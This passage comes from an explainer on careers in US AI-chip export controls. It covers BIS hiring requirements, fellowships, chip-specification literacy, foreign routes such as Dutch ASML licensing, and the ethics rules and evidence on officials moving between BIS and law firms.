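Most jobs at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require US citizenship, and some, such as the engineering posts in a recent notice, also require a Top Secret clearance and drug tests. An agency has to sponsor applicants for a clearance, and the investigation can take many months. Debts, drug use and close ties to foreign governments can cause problems, and it helps to keep good records of addresses, travel and foreign contacts.

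New law graduates usually enter the Justice Department through the Attorney General's Honors Program, which takes final-year students and people finishing judicial clerkships. In a clerkship, a young lawyer spends a year or two helping a judge research and write decisions. This is excellent preparation for a prosecutor but less important for someone who wants to write export rules, since courts rarely review those rules.

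For BIS policy and licensing jobs, experience matters more than a law degree. The export analyst notice required a year of specialized experience, including compliance or investigative work on export controls, which could come from outside government. A trade associate at a law firm or a compliance specialist at a server maker could meet much of that requirement. The harder part was experience as an organization's spokesperson to officials and top executives, which few junior people have. BIS took applications for one week, so candidates need a résumé ready in advance.

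Fellowships are another way in, and 80,000 Hours ranks them among the best entry points for people with technical backgrounds. It recommends Emerging Tech Policy, a free guide from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which also places fellows in Congress and federal agencies. An older route, the Presidential Management Fellows program, brought people with graduate degrees into many agencies until President Trump ended it in February 2025.

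For most newcomers with a law degree, a law firm's trade group is the easiest place to learn the EAR, and they learn it quickly there. A few years of that work would qualify them for a better government job than they could get straight from law school.

#### Learning about chips

A lawyer should be able to read a chip's data sheet, find the dense arithmetic speed rather than the inflated "sparse" one, and calculate its total processing performance. She should also know why memory limits Huawei's output, what packaging does, and how much electricity a thousand servers need. Spending an hour working through the specifications of three or four chips with a calculator is a good start.

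According to 80,000 Hours, someone without a long résumé can become a credible voice by writing one substantial, widely read analysis of a specific technical question. A law student who sent BIS a good comment on its remote access rule, with a workable definition of "linked" data centers, would have a better writing sample than most applicants.

#### Routes outside the United States

Foreign citizens can't get most of these government jobs, but they can work on American export law at law firms and companies. Many foreign lawyers qualify in New York after a one-year master's degree. The deemed export rules complicate some chip work for them until they become permanent residents.

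They can also work on their own country's controls. The Netherlands is the best example for chips. ASML, the lithography company, needs Dutch licenses to send many of its more advanced machines to China, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for two older models that Washington had been controlling. A Dutch lawyer can work on those decisions at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, at ASML or at a firm that advises its suppliers. The Netherlands has far fewer such jobs than Washington, but they deal with some of the more effective controls. American pressure limits how independently the Dutch can decide, and the MATCH Act would add to that pressure.

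GovAI's job, which has closed to applications, was open to lawyers qualified in the United States or the United Kingdom, and GovAI could sponsor visas. Most of the work was running a nonprofit, with only a little export control.

### Officials who move to law firms and advisers

Aaron Amundson ran BIS's Information Technology Controls Division and spent nearly 20 years in government. He now advises companies on AI, advanced chips and data centers at Latham & Watkins. His profile for prospective clients lists his work at BIS on classifications, licensing and CFIUS applications.

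Meghan Harris has moved between government and industry more often. She worked on export policy at BIS, the Defense Department and the White House, then at the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and the industry's trade association. In January 2026 Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm, put her in charge of a new export control practice and hired Kevin Kurland as a senior adviser. Kurland had spent almost 30 years at BIS, most recently in senior enforcement and policy posts. He said business leaders need advisers who can help them "inform policy decisions before they happen," according to BriefGlance's *Beacon Global Taps Ex-Officials for New Tech Export Control Practice* (2026). Beacon is therefore selling influence over future rules as well as advice on existing ones.

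Traffic also runs the other way, as Kessler's own move from private practice to BIS shows.

#### What the rules allow

A federal criminal law limits what former officials can say to the government on someone else's behalf. The bar's ethics rules add limits for lawyers, including those like Amundson whose government job was in policy or licensing. Suppose a BIS division director reviewed a supplier's application to send chips to a data center in Johor and helped write the rule on linked data centers, then joined a law firm.

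| What she wants to do | Criminal law | Model bar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ask BIS to approve the same application | Banned permanently | Banned unless BIS consents in writing |
| Help a colleague with it but never contact BIS | Generally allowed | Banned unless BIS consents in writing |
| Advise other companies on what "linked" means | Allowed | Allowed |
| Argue to BIS that another client's sites aren't linked | Allowed at once, unless she was a senior official | Allowed |

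Writing a general rule doesn't count as a matter involving specific parties, so neither set of limits stops her from using what she learned about it. She still can't reveal classified or confidential information. Senior officials, normally including those of Kurland's rank, have to wait a year before contacting their old agency for a client about any matter. A separate two-year ban covers specific cases that were pending under an official's responsibility in her last year, even if she never worked on them.

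Her new firm can still take the Johor application if it keeps her away from the file, gives her no share of the fee and notifies BIS. The D.C. bar rules are stricter in one respect, because they also cover matters substantially related to the one she handled. None of the bar rules apply to advisers who aren't lawyers, so a former reviewer who isn't a lawyer could join an advisory firm and help a company with the same application she once reviewed, as long as someone else talked to BIS.

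An official negotiating for a job must recuse herself from cases that affect the prospective employer. A lawyer who joins the government from a firm should generally avoid cases involving her former employer, or a client she served in the past year, unless an ethics official approves. These rules handle conflicts of interest involving particular companies much better than those involving policy. For example, a licensing officer who hopes to join a chipmaker in three years, but has no particular one in mind, doesn't have to recuse herself from anything.

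#### Whether the moves do more good than harm

Companies benefit from hiring former officials. According to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026), BIS now restricts contact between its staff and industry. A company that can't call a licensing officer can hire a former one, and honest companies will make fewer mistakes with that help. It is much harder to show that this keeps chips from anyone, since the same adviser can help a client work out exactly how much a rule allows. Government benefits when it hires people with industry knowledge, and how easily Nvidia got around the 2022 rule suggests that BIS could have used more of that knowledge.

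BIS has lost experience. At least three senior career officials had left or announced plans to leave by early March 2025, including Matt Borman, its longtime expert on the EAR, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses but Shaken by* (2025). But private employers probably didn't cause most of the recent losses. Bloomberg's sources describe people whom the new leadership forced out or ignored, while a person defending BIS calls many of them disgruntled. In either case, they would likely have left anyway. Keeping experts helps only if leaders listen to them. Career staff reportedly warned Kessler that the Affiliates Rule would be hard to carry out, and he went ahead, although that person denies this.

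An official might go easy on a company or law firm that could hire her. There is no public evidence that Amundson, Harris or Kurland did so, and there doesn't appear to be a study of this at BIS. Studies of two other agencies reached different conclusions. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and colleagues, followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. It found that the prospect of a private job generally went with tougher enforcement, apparently because winning hard cases impresses future employers, though there were some signs of leniency in one group. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, found that patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them.

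BIS's enforcement lawyers resemble those at the Securities and Exchange Commission, because they build a reputation by winning cases. Its licensing officers are like patent examiners. They make many small technical decisions that few outsiders see, and the applicants could later hire them. The risk of favoritism is therefore probably greater in licensing, though other departments review many of the sensitive applications, which limits how much one officer can favor an applicant.

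Kessler's control over individual licenses limits it further but shifts the risk to the top of the agency. According to Bloomberg's sources, he tells companies that complain about delays to call him to get a license approved. If the system works that way, companies will pay most for advisers whose calls he returns, and knowing the EAR will matter less.
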